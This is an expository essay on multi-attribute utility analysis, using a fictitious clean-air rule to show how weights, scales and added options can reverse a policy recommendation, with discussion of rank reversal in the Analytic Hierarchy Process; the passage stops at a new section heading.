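# Weighted utility in policy choice: how trade-offs between goods can reverse a recommendation

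## Turning a policy choice into a weighted sum

Multi-attribute utility analysis is a method for choosing between courses of action that do well on some criteria and badly on others. An analyst scores the consequences of each option on every criterion, positive for good and negative for bad, multiplies each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, adds the results, and recommends the option with the highest total. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, includes worked cases on sites for radioactive waste and on government services to exporters. The recommendation can reverse when somebody changes a weight, a scale, the baseline for gains and losses, or the wording of the question, and decision theorists disagree about what such a reversal means.

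### A clean-air rule

Suppose a government is considering two rules on air pollution. The strict rule, A, would prevent 100 deaths a year, cost $900 million and eliminate 2,000 jobs. The mild rule, B, would prevent 40 deaths, cost $200 million and eliminate 300 jobs. The third option, N, is to do nothing. The figures are fictitious and all cover the same year.

A, B and N are the *options*. Deaths avoided, cost and jobs are the *attributes* by which the government judges them (British officials tend to write "criteria"). N is also the *baseline* here, the state of affairs from which we measure gains and losses.

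A is best on deaths and worst on everything else, N is the reverse, and B is in between, so inspecting the figures does not settle the choice. Inspection can rule out only a *dominated option*, one that another option equals or beats on every attribute and beats on at least one. If a third rule avoided 35 deaths, cost $250 million and lost 300 jobs, the government could reject it at once, because B is cheaper, saves more people and loses no more jobs. The Department for Communities and Local Government warns that such cases are rare in practice. Its manual also advises officials who find a dominated option to ask whether it has some merit that their list of attributes has missed.

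To weigh these outcomes against each other, the government needs a common unit, here one million dollars. Each death avoided counts as +*v*, where *v* is a value the government must choose. Each million spent counts as −1, and each job lost counts as −0.1. These numbers are *signed utilities*, which measure how good or bad an outcome is relative to a stated zero, in this case N. If *v* is 10, the sums are as follows.

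| Option | Deaths avoided | Cost | Jobs lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strict rule) | 100 × 10 = +1,000 | −900 | 2,000 × −0.1 = −200 | −100 |
| B (mild rule) | 40 × 10 = +400 | −200 | 300 × −0.1 = −30 | +170 |
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins, and A, the rule that saves the most lives, finishes below doing nothing. A different *v* can produce a different winner.

The multipliers 10, 1 and 0.1 are *weights*. Their ratios matter because each one is a *trade-off rate*, the amount of one attribute that exactly makes up for one unit of another. At these weights, one avoided death makes up for $10 million of spending or 100 lost jobs, and one lost job is as bad as $100,000 of cost. A minister who approves *v* = 10 has implicitly agreed to give up 100 jobs to save one life.

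For any number of attributes the rule is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute *i*, uᵢ turns that level into a score, wᵢ is the weight, and U is the total. Theorists call this an *additive utility function*. In the clean-air case, u₁ is the number of deaths avoided, u₂ is minus the number of millions spent, and u₃ is minus the number of jobs lost. Because the scores include the minus signs, the weights are all positive.

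All of those scores are linear, so the hundredth death avoided counts for as much as the first. The formula does not require this, and many ordinary preferences violate it. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the example of a shopper who prefers three pairs of pants and no jacket to three jackets and no pants, but also prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. No fixed value per item can reproduce both choices, since the first makes a pair of pants worth more than a jacket, and six pairs should then beat the mixture. If the score is a curve, with each further pair of pants adding less than the one before, the mixture can come out ahead while the total is still a sum.

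Real applications can have many more than three attributes. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) cites a 1998 study for the US Air Force in which analysts scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes, with a curve and a weight for each attribute.

### From Franklin's letter to Keeney and Raiffa

People weighed reasons on paper long before anyone had a theory of it. In September 1772, Benjamin Franklin wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was unsure whether to accept a post, and described his own method for making decisions. He divided a sheet into two columns, pro and con, and noted reasons as they occurred to him over three or four days. He then estimated their weights and struck out those that balanced, such as a pro and a con of equal weight, or one pro and two cons that together equaled it. He chose the side that had reasons left over. Franklin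 called this "moral or prudential algebra" and admitted that reasons do not have the precision of algebraic quantities.

The same procedure works for the clean-air case. At $10 million per death avoided, B's cost and lost jobs cancel 23 of its 40 avoided deaths. The 17 left on the pro side are worth $170 million, which is B's total. A avoids 100 deaths, but it would have to avoid 110 to cancel its harms.

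Franklin's letter didn't explain what the weights are or when it makes sense to cancel one reason against another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility and Leonard Savage's work on the foundations of statistics supplied the mathematics in the 1940s and 1950s, but it was of little direct use to people facing complicated decisions. The Department for Communities and Local Government dates the practical breakthrough to 1976, when Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which set out procedures for checking whether attributes are independent and for estimating the function that combines them.

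Keeney had been testing the approach for some years by then. For a doctoral dissertation, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The nurse had to balance the risk of leaving doctors short of blood against the risk that surplus blood would pass its legal shelf life, then 21 days. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training. Keeney (1975) reports in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that the questioning still went smoothly and produced a two-attribute utility function that seemed to represent the nurse's preferences reasonably well.

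### What the totals mean

If someone only wants to know which option to pick, only the order of the numbers matters. B has 170, N has 0 and A has −100, but 3, 2 and 1 would do as well. Bouyssou and Pirlot call such a scale ordinal, meaning that any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good set of numbers. An ordinal scale still requires that the person's preferences don't run in a circle. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, imagines somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because tea's number would have to be both higher and lower than hot chocolate's.

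People often also want the gaps between the numbers to measure strength of preference. Smith and Dyer give the example of a young doctor comparing job locations, who scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Changing Boston's score to 99 would preserve the ranking but misrepresent the strength of the doctor's preferences, because the doctor also means that moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points).

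Some economists distrust this second reading because no choice reveals that one improvement is bigger than another. A choice between two cities reveals only which one the doctor prefers. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked which improvement was bigger, the only sensible reply would be to ask what the question meant. Morton concedes that nobody can observe strength of preference from outside, but defends the idea because most of us find it natural. For example, a thirsty person on a hot day may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to nothing.

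Trade-offs can also be measured by willingness to pay. Suppose the doctor would be equally happy with $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, with both salaries adjusted for the cost of living and the jobs equally prestigious. Then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year more to the doctor than Ann Arbor, and the figure comes from a choice the doctor could really face. The clean-air totals can be read the same way. B's +170 means that B could cost another $170 million before it was no better than doing nothing, and A's −100 means that A would have to cost $100 million less to be as good as doing nothing. Smith began the exchange with Dyer hoping that willingness to pay would make talk of strength of preference unnecessary. By the end, both agreed that it relies on the same assumptions, and also assumes that the price of an attribute stays the same however much money the person has.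 That extra assumption may fail, since a better-paid doctor might well pay more to live in San Francisco.

Preferences between gambles give yet another scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, outcomes can be assigned numbers such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The number for N can be found by asking the government at what probability it would be indifferent between N for certain and a gamble that yields B with that probability and A otherwise. If its utilities for A, N and B are −100, 0 and 170, the answer has to be about 37 percent, because the gamble's expected utility is then 0.37 × 170 − 0.63 × 100, which is about 0, the utility of N.

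The scale from gambles need not agree with the scale from improvements. A cautious government might regard the steps from −100 to 0 and from 0 to +100 as equally large improvements and still refuse to swap a certain 0 for a coin toss between −100 and +100. Dyer (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)*, stresses this distinction, which is easy to miss in practice because a column of totals looks the same whichever question produced it. The clean-air totals are prices, so anyone who averages them over uncertain outcomes is also assuming that the government is indifferent to risk in money.

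On all of these readings, the government can multiply every total by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing any comparison. Many analysts like totals that run from 0, for an imaginary option with the worst level on every attribute, to 1, for one with the best level on every attribute. In the clean-air case those options score −1,100 (no deaths avoided, $900 million spent, 2,000 jobs lost) and +1,000 (100 deaths avoided, no money spent, no jobs lost). Adding 1,100 to each total and dividing by 2,100 gives A 0.476, N 0.524 and B 0.605. B is still first, the gap between B and N is still 1.7 times the gap between N and A, and the gamble that matches N still needs a 37 percent chance of B. A's total is no longer negative, but the minus sign showed only that A is worse than N. Where zero should lie is a separate question. The rescaling must also apply to the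 whole sum, because multiplying the scores on a single attribute while leaving its weight alone changes the trade-off rates and possibly the winner.

### When adding is legitimate

In a weighted sum, each attribute contributes to the total independently of the others. Whether a person's preferences work this way depends on the person, and theorists have worked out the conditions preferences must meet for a weighted sum to represent them.

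For outcomes that are certain, the condition is *preferential independence*. As Keeney defines it, two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if preferences between combinations of the two do not depend on the level at which the rest stay fixed. In the clean-air case the number of dollars that the government would give up to avoid one more death must be the same whether 300 jobs are going or 2,000. The same must hold for every other way of dividing up the attributes. With three or more attributes, Smith and Dyer note, an additive function exists if and only if this is so. (With only two there is no third attribute to hold fixed, and theorists use a related but more intricate condition on the exchanges between them.)

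The Department for Communities and Local Government has officials test the condition by asking whether they can score the options on one criterion without knowing the scores on the others. In its example, a trifle fails the test because how much more jelly a diner would like depends on how much custard and sponge there already is. A weighted sum of the ingredients will therefore not in general rank trifles as the diner would. In Morton's example, the value of extra rooms depends on how much the buyer paid for the house. A buyer who got it cheaply can use the rooms for parties, while a buyer who spent everything on it just has more to clean.

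Health is the classic case of two goods, length and quality of life, that are worth more together. Economists often measure it in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of a life by a factor for its quality, from 0 for a state comparable to death to 1 for perfect health. Twenty years at 0.6 come to 12, and fifty years at 0.2 come to 10. Suppose a sum replaces the product, with equal weight on quality, scored from 0 (at 0.2) to 1 (at perfect health), and length, scored from 0 (no years) to 1 (fifty years). The shorter, healthier life then gets 0.45 and the longer, less healthy one gets 0.5, so the order is wrong. Different weights would correct the order for this pair but make it wrong for others. As Morton points out, a life extension of zero length is worthless however good the health in it, yet a sum would still award points for the quality.

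Quality multiplied by length can still be turned into a sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As long as neither factor is zero, adding log-quality to log-length ranks every life exactly as the product does. But preferential independence guarantees only that some set of curves will make addition work, and these may not be the curves a person gives when an analyst asks about one attribute at a time. In an example from Smith and Dyer, an imaginary decision maker values quality multiplied by the square root of years and by a factor for consumption. Asked which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6, but the additive function that ranks lives correctly needs the answer 0.447. To arrive at that number, the person would have to work out how many years to give up for each half of the improvement. Analysts rarely ask people to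 do that. Their simpler question is safe only under what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which requires an improvement on one attribute to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. The condition fails here because better health is worth more to someone with fifty years to enjoy it. Smith, a prize-winning decision analyst, admits to not having appreciated this before the argument with Dyer, and the two list published applications that justify their sums by preferential independence alone.

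The requirement is stricter under risk. *Additive independence* holds when a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the chances of each level on each attribute, not on how those levels are combined. Suppose one coin toss yields either fifty years in perfect health or ten years at quality 0.2, and another yields either ten years in perfect health or fifty years at 0.2. Both give an even chance of fifty years or ten, and an even chance of good health or bad, so any sum must score them as equal, including the logarithmic sum that ranks lives correctly when outcomes are certain. But the first toss averages 26 quality-adjusted years and the second averages 10.

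The same test applies to clean air. Suppose two policies each have two equally likely outcomes. The first will either avoid 100 deaths and lose no jobs, or avoid no deaths and lose 2,000 jobs. The second will either avoid 100 deaths and lose 2,000 jobs, or have no effect on deaths or jobs. Leaving cost aside, the weights used above give both policies an expected total of +400. A minister who dreads having to explain 2,000 lost jobs without any lives saved will prefer the second policy, and no additive function can represent that preference.

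There is a middle course between a plain sum and giving up on formulas. Suppose that a person's attitude to gambles on each attribute does not depend on the level of the other, a property that Keeney calls utility independence. For two attributes, with every score running from 0 to 1, the function must then take the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The constant k₁ is the utility of having the best level of the first attribute with the worst of the second, and k₂ is the reverse. If they sum to 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive. If each is 0.3, either good alone is worth 0.3 but both together are worth 1, so 0.4 comes only from the combination. If the constants sum to more than 1, the goods are partial substitutes, and having both is worth less than the sum of their separate values. Keeney proves a similar result for three or more attributes and suggests that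 the simple forms may be good approximations even when the conditions do not hold exactly.

When the value of one attribute depends on the level of another, the Department for Communities and Local Government prefers simpler fixes. Officials can combine the two attributes into one, as health economists do with length and quality of life, and include the result in an ordinary weighted sum. Or they can set a minimum standard for each attribute and reject any option that falls below it, which often excludes the range where the interaction causes problems.

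For the clean-air rules, cost and jobs are the two attributes that may not be safe to score separately. If A's $900 million is paid through higher electricity bills in the same towns that lose the 2,000 jobs, the combined harm is probably greater than the sum of the two, and a single attribute such as lost household income would work better. The government would also have to check that the $900 million does not already include the lost wages, or it would count them against A twice.

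## How a change of weight or scale reverses the ranking

At $10 million per death avoided, B wins the clean-air calculation, but a high enough *v* would make A win. A scores 100*v* − 1,100 and B scores 40*v* − 230, so they tie when 60*v* = 870, which gives *v* = 14.5, or $14.5 million per death avoided. This is the *switching weight* for A and B, above which the recommendation changes from B to A.

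The figure is the extra cost per additional death avoided by choosing A over B. A avoids 60 more deaths than B, but it costs $700 million more and loses 1,700 more jobs, which at $100,000 each come to $170 million. The total is $870 million, or $14.5 million per death avoided, so A ranks above B for anyone willing to pay more than that to avoid a death. By the same calculation, B ties with N at *v* = 5.75 and A ties with N at *v* = 11.

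| Value of a death avoided, *v* ($ million) | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 5.75 | N, B, A |
| 5.75 to 11 | B, N, A |
| 11 to 14.5 | B, A, N |
| above 14.5 | A, B, N |

Moving the weight past 11 swaps second and third place but leaves B first, so only two of the three switching weights matter for the choice. A minister who is unsure whether a death avoided is worth $7 million or $13 million can still choose B.

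Any weight in an additive utility function has a switching weight for each pair of options that differ on that attribute. Write dᵢ for the first option's score minus the second's on attribute *i*. Then the switching weight for attribute *k*, with the other weights fixed, is

wₖ* = −(Σ wᵢdᵢ) / dₖ, summing over every attribute except *k*.

When *v* is 10, B's lead hardly depends on the weight given to a lost job. For A to beat B, a lost job would have to count for about −$59,000, which nobody could accept because it treats the loss as a benefit. N overtakes B only when a lost job counts for more than $667,000, nearly seven times the original figure.

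### Why near misses are cheap

The totals change smoothly with *v*, but the recommendation changes only when *v* crosses a switching weight. Raising *v* from 10 to 14 does not change the choice, while raising it from 14.4 to 14.6 replaces B with A. A small change in the weight can reverse the recommendation only if the weight was already close to a switching weight.

Choosing wrongly also costs little when the right weight is close to the switching weight. Suppose the right value is 15 and the government uses 14. It chooses B, worth $370 million at the right value, over A, worth $400 million. The loss is $30 million on a program costing hundreds of millions. Picking the wrong one of A and B costs $60 million for every million by which the right *v* differs from 14.5. If the right value is 20, choosing B loses $330 million. A government that uses 14.4 when the right value is 30 loses $930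 million, even though the weight it used is close to the switching weight.

The loss is small only when measured by the totals. At exactly 14.5, A and B have equal totals, but the two rules differ by 60 deaths a year and 1,700 jobs. The people who keep their jobs under B are mostly not the people who would have lived under A, so both groups have good reason to care which rule is chosen in a near tie.

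Changing the weights is more likely to alter the full ranking than the winner. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, traced every switch in an example with eight suppliers and five attributes, using a new scoring rule that pulls each score toward the supplier's own average before adding. The starting weights were 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. As the first weight moved from 0.05 to 0.60, with the others rescaled in proportion, fifteen pairs of suppliers changed places, but the leader stayed the same. Moving the third weight over the same range produced ten swaps, only one of which, at 0.507, changed the winner. A plain weighted sum of the same scores puts that change at 0.503, so the new scoring rule makes little difference to it. The full order of eight held only while the first weight stayed between 0.270 and 0.313. A buyer who will contract with the best four suppliers therefore has more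 reason to worry about these weights than a buyer who needs only one.

All of these calculations move one weight at a time. Analysts who doubt several weights at once can test many combinations together.

### The same weights on a different scale

The weights so far apply to natural units: a death, a million dollars, a job. Many analysts instead score the options on each attribute, from 0 for the worst of them to 100 for the best, and give the attributes weights that add up to 1. Suppose the government chooses weights of 0.5 for deaths, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for jobs. A then scores 50, B 60.3 and N 50, so B ranks first.

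Now somebody proposes a fourth rule, C, which would avoid 100 deaths and eliminate 2,000 jobs, like A, but would cost $3,600 million. A dominates C, so nobody has a reason to choose C. But C is now the most expensive option, so it scores 0 on the cost scale and the other rules' cost scores rise.

| Option | Deaths score | Cost score, without C | Cost score, with C | Jobs score | Total, without C | Total, with C |
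|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 72.5 |
| B | 40 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 85 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| N | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 100 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 50 |

A now wins, although its own consequences and B's are what they were before, and so are the weights.

What changed is the trade-off rate. Avoiding 100 deaths earns 50 points, or half a point per death. Before C arrived, a saving of $900 million earned 30 points, so one point cost $30 million and a death avoided was worth $15 million. With C on the list it takes a saving of $3,600 million to earn the same 30 points. One point now costs $120 million, and a death avoided is worth $60 million. The implied price of a lost job has also quadrupled, from $300,000 to $1.2 million. (B could win at $15 million per death, above the earlier switching weight of 14.5, because a job was dearer on this scale. At $300,000 a job,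 A overtakes B only at about $20.2 million per death.)

C could cost somewhat less and still reverse the ranking, since any copy of A costing more than about $1,615 million would put A ahead of B. An official who favored A could therefore get it chosen by adding a proposal with no chance of being chosen itself, and a colleague who checked the weights would find nothing wrong with them.

Vargas, in *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories*, notes that the weights in a multi-attribute utility function are scaling constants and do not express how important an attribute is. Vargas adds that many practitioners miss this difference and that decision makers run into difficulty when the ranges vary. For example, the judgment that deaths matter more than cost is not enough to set a weight of 0.5 without specifying how many deaths and how much cost are being compared.

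In the supplier example, Edalatpanah added a ninth supplier that was worse than the other eight on all five attributes, and three pairs of the original eight changed places. Removing each of the original suppliers in turn changed the order of some of the remaining ones in three of the eight cases. Rescaling kept the suppliers in the same order on each attribute, but it shrank or stretched the gaps between them by a different factor on each, which changed how much a gap on one attribute counted relative to a gap on another. Edalatpanah proves that if the ends of each scale are fixed in advance, adding or removing an option cannot change any other option's score.

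Fixing the ends of the scale keeps the ranking stable but does not ensure that it is right. Had the government used a cost scale from $0 to $3,600 million from the start, with the same weights, A would have won with or without C, but the weights would have implied a value of $60 million per death. If the government believes the right figure is $15 million, it must make the weight on cost four times as large relative to the other weights, because the cost range is four times as wide. The weights become about 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11, and B leads again with 79.1 points against 73.7 for both A and N. Swing weighting, which asks people to value the move from worst to best on each attribute, is meant to produce this adjustment, though people often neglect the ranges when they answer.

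### Whether a new option may reorder the old ones

The longest argument about such reversals concerns the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty of the University of Pittsburgh developed. Users compare options two at a time on each attribute and state how many times better one is than the other. The method converts these ratios into scores that add up to 1 on each attribute. The user then multiplies each score by the attribute's weight and adds the results for each option, as before.

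Suppose two options, P and Q, are scored on two equally weighted attributes, and the scores on each attribute are scaled to sum to 1. P is four times as good as Q on the first attribute, so P scores 0.8 and Q scores 0.2. Q is three times as good as P on the second, so P scores 0.25 and Q scores 0.75. P wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If an exact copy of P is added, the ratios for P, Q and the copy are 4, 1 and 4 on the first attribute, so P's score there drops to 4/9. On the second they are 1, 3 and 1, so Q's score there drops to 3/5. P and its copy end with 0.322 each, and Q wins with 0.356. The copy takes a much larger share of the total on the first attribute, where P is strong, than on the second, so the attribute that favors P loses influence.

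Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published the first systematic demonstration of rank reversal in 1983. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025), Belton and Gear showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reverse the order of the original options. Saaty and Luis Vargas answered that a reversal may be proper because a new option can change the context of the decision. In 1990, the decision analyst James Dyer disagreed, arguing that many of these cases violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available.

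Saaty defends rank reversal with examples in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. In one, a woman in a small town slightly prefers hat A to hat B. When the clerk produces a second hat identical to A, she buys B, because she does not want to meet somebody wearing the same hat. In another, a company prefers Jack to Susan because he is better at computing, which it badly needs, although she is better at everything else. The company then hires John, who can also use computers, though not as well as Jack, and Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. Saaty thinks a method that can never reverse a ranking must get such cases wrong.

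These reversals are reasonable, but utility theory can produce them too. A hat with a twin is less rare than it was, and a second computer expert adds less than the first, so the consequences of choosing A or Jack have changed and an analyst can enter new scores for them. Saaty does this for the hats. Before the copy appears, he rates A and B as equally rare, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Afterwards, he rates B as six times as rare as A. This new judgment would make B win by 0.61 to 0.39 even if the third hat were left out of the sum. Without the new judgment, A would stay ahead of B when the copy was added. In the example with P and Q, by contrast, nobody revised a judgment about either option.

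Saaty also borrows an example from the decision theorist Milan Zeleny, in which option A₃ pays 4 in one state of the world and 3 in the other, while A₄ pays 6 or 0. If the probability of the first state is picked at random, A₃ is the better bet 60 percent of the time. If a third option, A₅, pays 3.3 in both states, it is the best of the three 30 percent of the time. That 30 percent comes entirely out of A₃'s share, so A₄, still at 40 percent, is now most often best. The ranking reverses because this method counts how often each option is best and ignores by how much. On average A₃ pays 3.5, A₅ 3.3 and A₄ 3.0, so ranking by expected payoff puts A₃ first with or without A₅.

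Saaty makes a better argument about where standards come from. Someone who has eaten in only two restaurants has no settled standard for judging them, and a third may change their idea of what good food is. Saaty therefore distinguishes absolute measurement, for people with enough experience to judge each option against a standard, from relative measurement, for people who can only compare the available options with each other. In Saaty's example, the US Food and Drug Administration rates an experimental drug against its guidelines, while a dying patient compares the available drugs. Rankings may reverse under relative measurement but not under absolute measurement.

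A new option can teach people something about the old ones. Dyer's side objects to a formula that adjusts the ranking whether or not anyone has learned anything. A government that reads about rule C learns nothing about what a life is worth, so a method that quadruples the price put on a life anyway is wrong. When scarcity or new information does matter, it is safer to say so and change the score.

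Saaty and Vargas also offered a variant, the ideal mode, which divides every score on an attribute by the best score instead of by the total. P then gets 0.667 and Q 0.625. Adding a copy of P or a dominated option changes neither total, because neither addition raises the best score on any attribute. But if the best scores are recalculated each time an option is added, a newcomer that is best on one attribute can still reverse the ranking. Suppose option R is twice as good as P on the first attribute and a tenth as good on the second. P's score on the first attribute halves, and the totals become 0.417 for P, 0.563 for Q and 0.517 for R, so adding R moves Q ahead of P even though R does not win.

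### How common reversals are

Nobody has counted how often such reversals change real policies. But in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 27 worked examples from 20 published methods and applied tests that Xiaoting Wang and Evangelos Triantaphyllou proposed in 2008.

The first test made each losing option slightly worse, and the winner still won in 26 of the 27 examples. The second test gave each method only two options at a time. It found cycles, such as A beating B, B beating N and N beating A, in four examples (14.8 percent). The third test combined the pairwise results into a ranking and compared it with the method's ranking of all the options at once. The two rankings disagreed in 13 examples (48.1 percent).

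The clean-air case fails the last test too if the weight on deaths rises slightly, to 0.51, and the other weights shrink in proportion. When only two options are present, best-to-worst scaling gives 51 points to the one that avoids more deaths and 49 to the other. The pairwise comparisons therefore rank A first, B second and N third, with no cycle. But when all three options are present, B comes first with 59.9 points against 51 for A.

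The inventors of these methods had chosen most of the examples to show their methods working, so the 48 percent does not come from cases designed to make the methods fail. However, many of the methods are more elaborate than a weighted sum, and 27 textbook cases are not a sample of government decisions. The success rate on the first test also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers worsened each option by no more than its gap to the next one down (or, for the last option, a typical gap), so the test would not usually produce an option as extreme as C.

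Whether a reversal counts against a method depends on what the ranking is for. According to Cabral and colleagues, Wang and Triantaphyllou treat reversals as faults that a reliable method should not have. José Figueira and Bernard Roy replied that there is no true ranking to discover, so some instability only reflects vague information. Their reply is fair when the options are nearly tied and the judgments are rough, but it is harder to accept when the ranking depends on whether the computer received the options in pairs or all together.

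Reversals can also start earlier, when a method turns people's comparisons into numbers. Mazurek and Calvo found an example in a NASA manual on living quarters for Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. Astronauts compared 20 features in pairs and said only which was more important. Analysts entered "more important" as 2 and a tie as 1, then calculated weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Mazurek and Calvo kept the astronauts' answers for the first six features but tried other numbers in place of 2. With 2, trash removal ranks above a room table, with weights of 0.163 and 0.162. The order switches somewhere between 3 and 4, and with 6 the table has a weight of 0.147 and trash removal 0.137.

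The reversal happens because the standard calculation, the eigenvector method, gives a feature more credit for beating a feature that itself has a high weight. Changing the 2 changes the size of that credit. An alternative is to weight each feature by the geometric mean of its ratios. Raising every ratio to the same power then raises every weight to that power, which cannot change the order. In the NASA case, this method gives the table and trash removal equal weight whatever number is used, which seems right, since each won two comparisons, lost two and tied one. So the reversal was between two features that were nearly level to begin with.

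In *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, Furtado and Johnson (2026) use "rank reversal" for a different problem, in which the calculated weights contradict a comparison that the person made. They generated 50,000 random sets of comparisons for each number of options. Weights drawn at random contradict half of the comparisons. The eigenvector method contradicted 22 percent with three options, 42 percent with ten and 47 percent with 25. The geometric mean also contradicted 22 percent with three options, but did better with more options, at 37 percent for ten and 42 percent for 25.

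Some contradictions are unavoidable because comparisons can run in a circle, like those between tea, coffee and hot chocolate. With three options, a quarter of random sets are circular, and each forces one contradiction among its three pairs. This accounts for about 8 of the 22 percentage points. The rest arise because the method lets strong judgments outweigh a weak one. Real people's comparisons are much less chaotic than random numbers, so these rates are more useful for comparing the two calculations than for estimating how often an actual user would be overruled.

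### Options that no weights can select

With linear scores, a reasonable option can fail to win under any set of weights, so choosing the weights is not equivalent to choosing the option. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two attributes. None dominates another. If the first attribute has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced option never wins.

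Theorists call an option *efficient* if no other option dominates it, and *supported* if some set of linear weights ranks it first or ties it for first. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) notes that a weighted sum can find only supported options. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line joining (10, 0) and (0, 10). Changing the weights can change which of those two endpoints scores higher, but it can never put (4, 4) first.

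This can happen to the mild clean-air rule, B. If a lost job is valued at $100,000, B ranks first for some values of *v* only if it costs less than $410 million. If it cost $500 million, it would beat N only when *v* was above 13.25 and A only when *v* was below 9.5, so it would never rank first. It would still be far cheaper than A, eliminate far fewer jobs, and save 40 lives that N would not. A minister who varied *v* to find out which options could rank first would see the top choice change from N to A at 11, and might conclude that the compromise had no advantages.

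How many efficient options weighting misses depends on the problem. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Mota, Paquete and Vanderpooten, 2025) studies networks that must connect a set of points while minimizing two kinds of cost. In small networks where the two costs tended to rise together, about 28 of 87 efficient cost combinations could win outright under some weights. In larger networks with a wide range of costs and strong conflict between the two kinds, about 451 of 32,117 could, or 1.4 percent. The others could at best tie for first place, and most could not even tie. These artificial networks have an enormous number of possible designs, so there is no reason to expect the same proportion among three or four policies. Similar gaps appear in finance. *On the Computation of the Efficient Frontier in Advanced Sparse Portfolio Optimization*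 (2025) gives an example with a limit on how many assets an investor may hold, where linear weighting always misses one of the efficient portfolios.

The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that linear weights tend to produce extreme choices. For example, a government might be free to split ten units between two goods in any proportion. At equal weights, all the splits tie. If the first good has a weight of 0.51, the best choice is ten units of it and none of the second, but at 0.49 the best choice is ten units of the second and none of the first.

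Curved scores can favor a mixture, as they did for the shopper with the pants and jackets. If each attribute's score is the square root of its level and the weights are equal, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each get about 1.58 and (4, 4) gets 2. The balanced option wins for any *w* between about 0.37 and 0.63. When the government can choose any split, a weight of 0.5 now leads to five units of each good, and a weight of 0.6 leads to about 6.9 and 3.1. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that rules penalizing large shortfalls more than proportionally can single out each mixture on a straight line of options like this one. A stricter rule judges every option by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal. The balanced option also wins under this rule if the ideal is (10, 10), because it falls short by only 6 on each attribute,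 while the extremes fall short by 10 on one.

Each of these rules builds in the value judgment that doing very badly on one attribute is worse than a linear score implies. Someone who does not share that judgment has no reason to regret passing over (4, 4). If the same choice comes up every year, a government can alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and average five units of each good, which is better than four. This argument fails if the decision comes up only once, or if the people who go without in the first year are not the ones who benefit in the second.

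## The view that weights are trade-offs to be drawn out of the decision maker

Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa, Ward Edwards and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who between them wrote much of the early literature on applied decision analysis, held that only the decision maker can supply the weights used in this arithmetic. In their view, the weight on an attribute is a trade-off the decision maker is prepared to make, so the analyst has to ask for it rather than look it up.

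These analysts treat a reversal as useful information. The clean-air recommendation changes from B to A at $14.5 million per death avoided, so a minister choosing between those rules must decide whether avoiding a death is worth that much, and can set aside most other doubts. Two officials who favor different rules can learn whether they disagree about the value of a life, the value of a job or the forecast of deaths. The US Department of Energy (1986) gave a similar reason for using the method to compare nuclear waste sites. The method separates factual judgments about what would happen at a site from value judgments about how much it would matter, and outsiders can inspect and dispute both.

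### Why "how important is safety?" has no answer

A trade-off needs an amount on each side. Most ministers would say that safety is more important than cost, but no weight can be derived from that statement alone. The same minister might refuse to spend $900 million to avoid one death and gladly spend $1 million to avoid a hundred, without contradicting it. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, discusses twelve mistakes that people often make in stating trade-offs.

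The mistake that matters most for reversals is weighting an attribute without considering how far the options differ on it. This mistake let the arrival of rule C quadruple the implied price of a life. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, quote eight warnings against it from the decision-analysis literature. In one, from 1994, Edwards and a colleague called a technique Edwards had devised "not intellectually acceptable" because its users rated the importance of each attribute and ignored its range. Yet Parnell and Trainor, who taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, found that students say they understand the point and then go back to rating general importance when they weight attributes they think they know.

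### Swings, matches and lotteries

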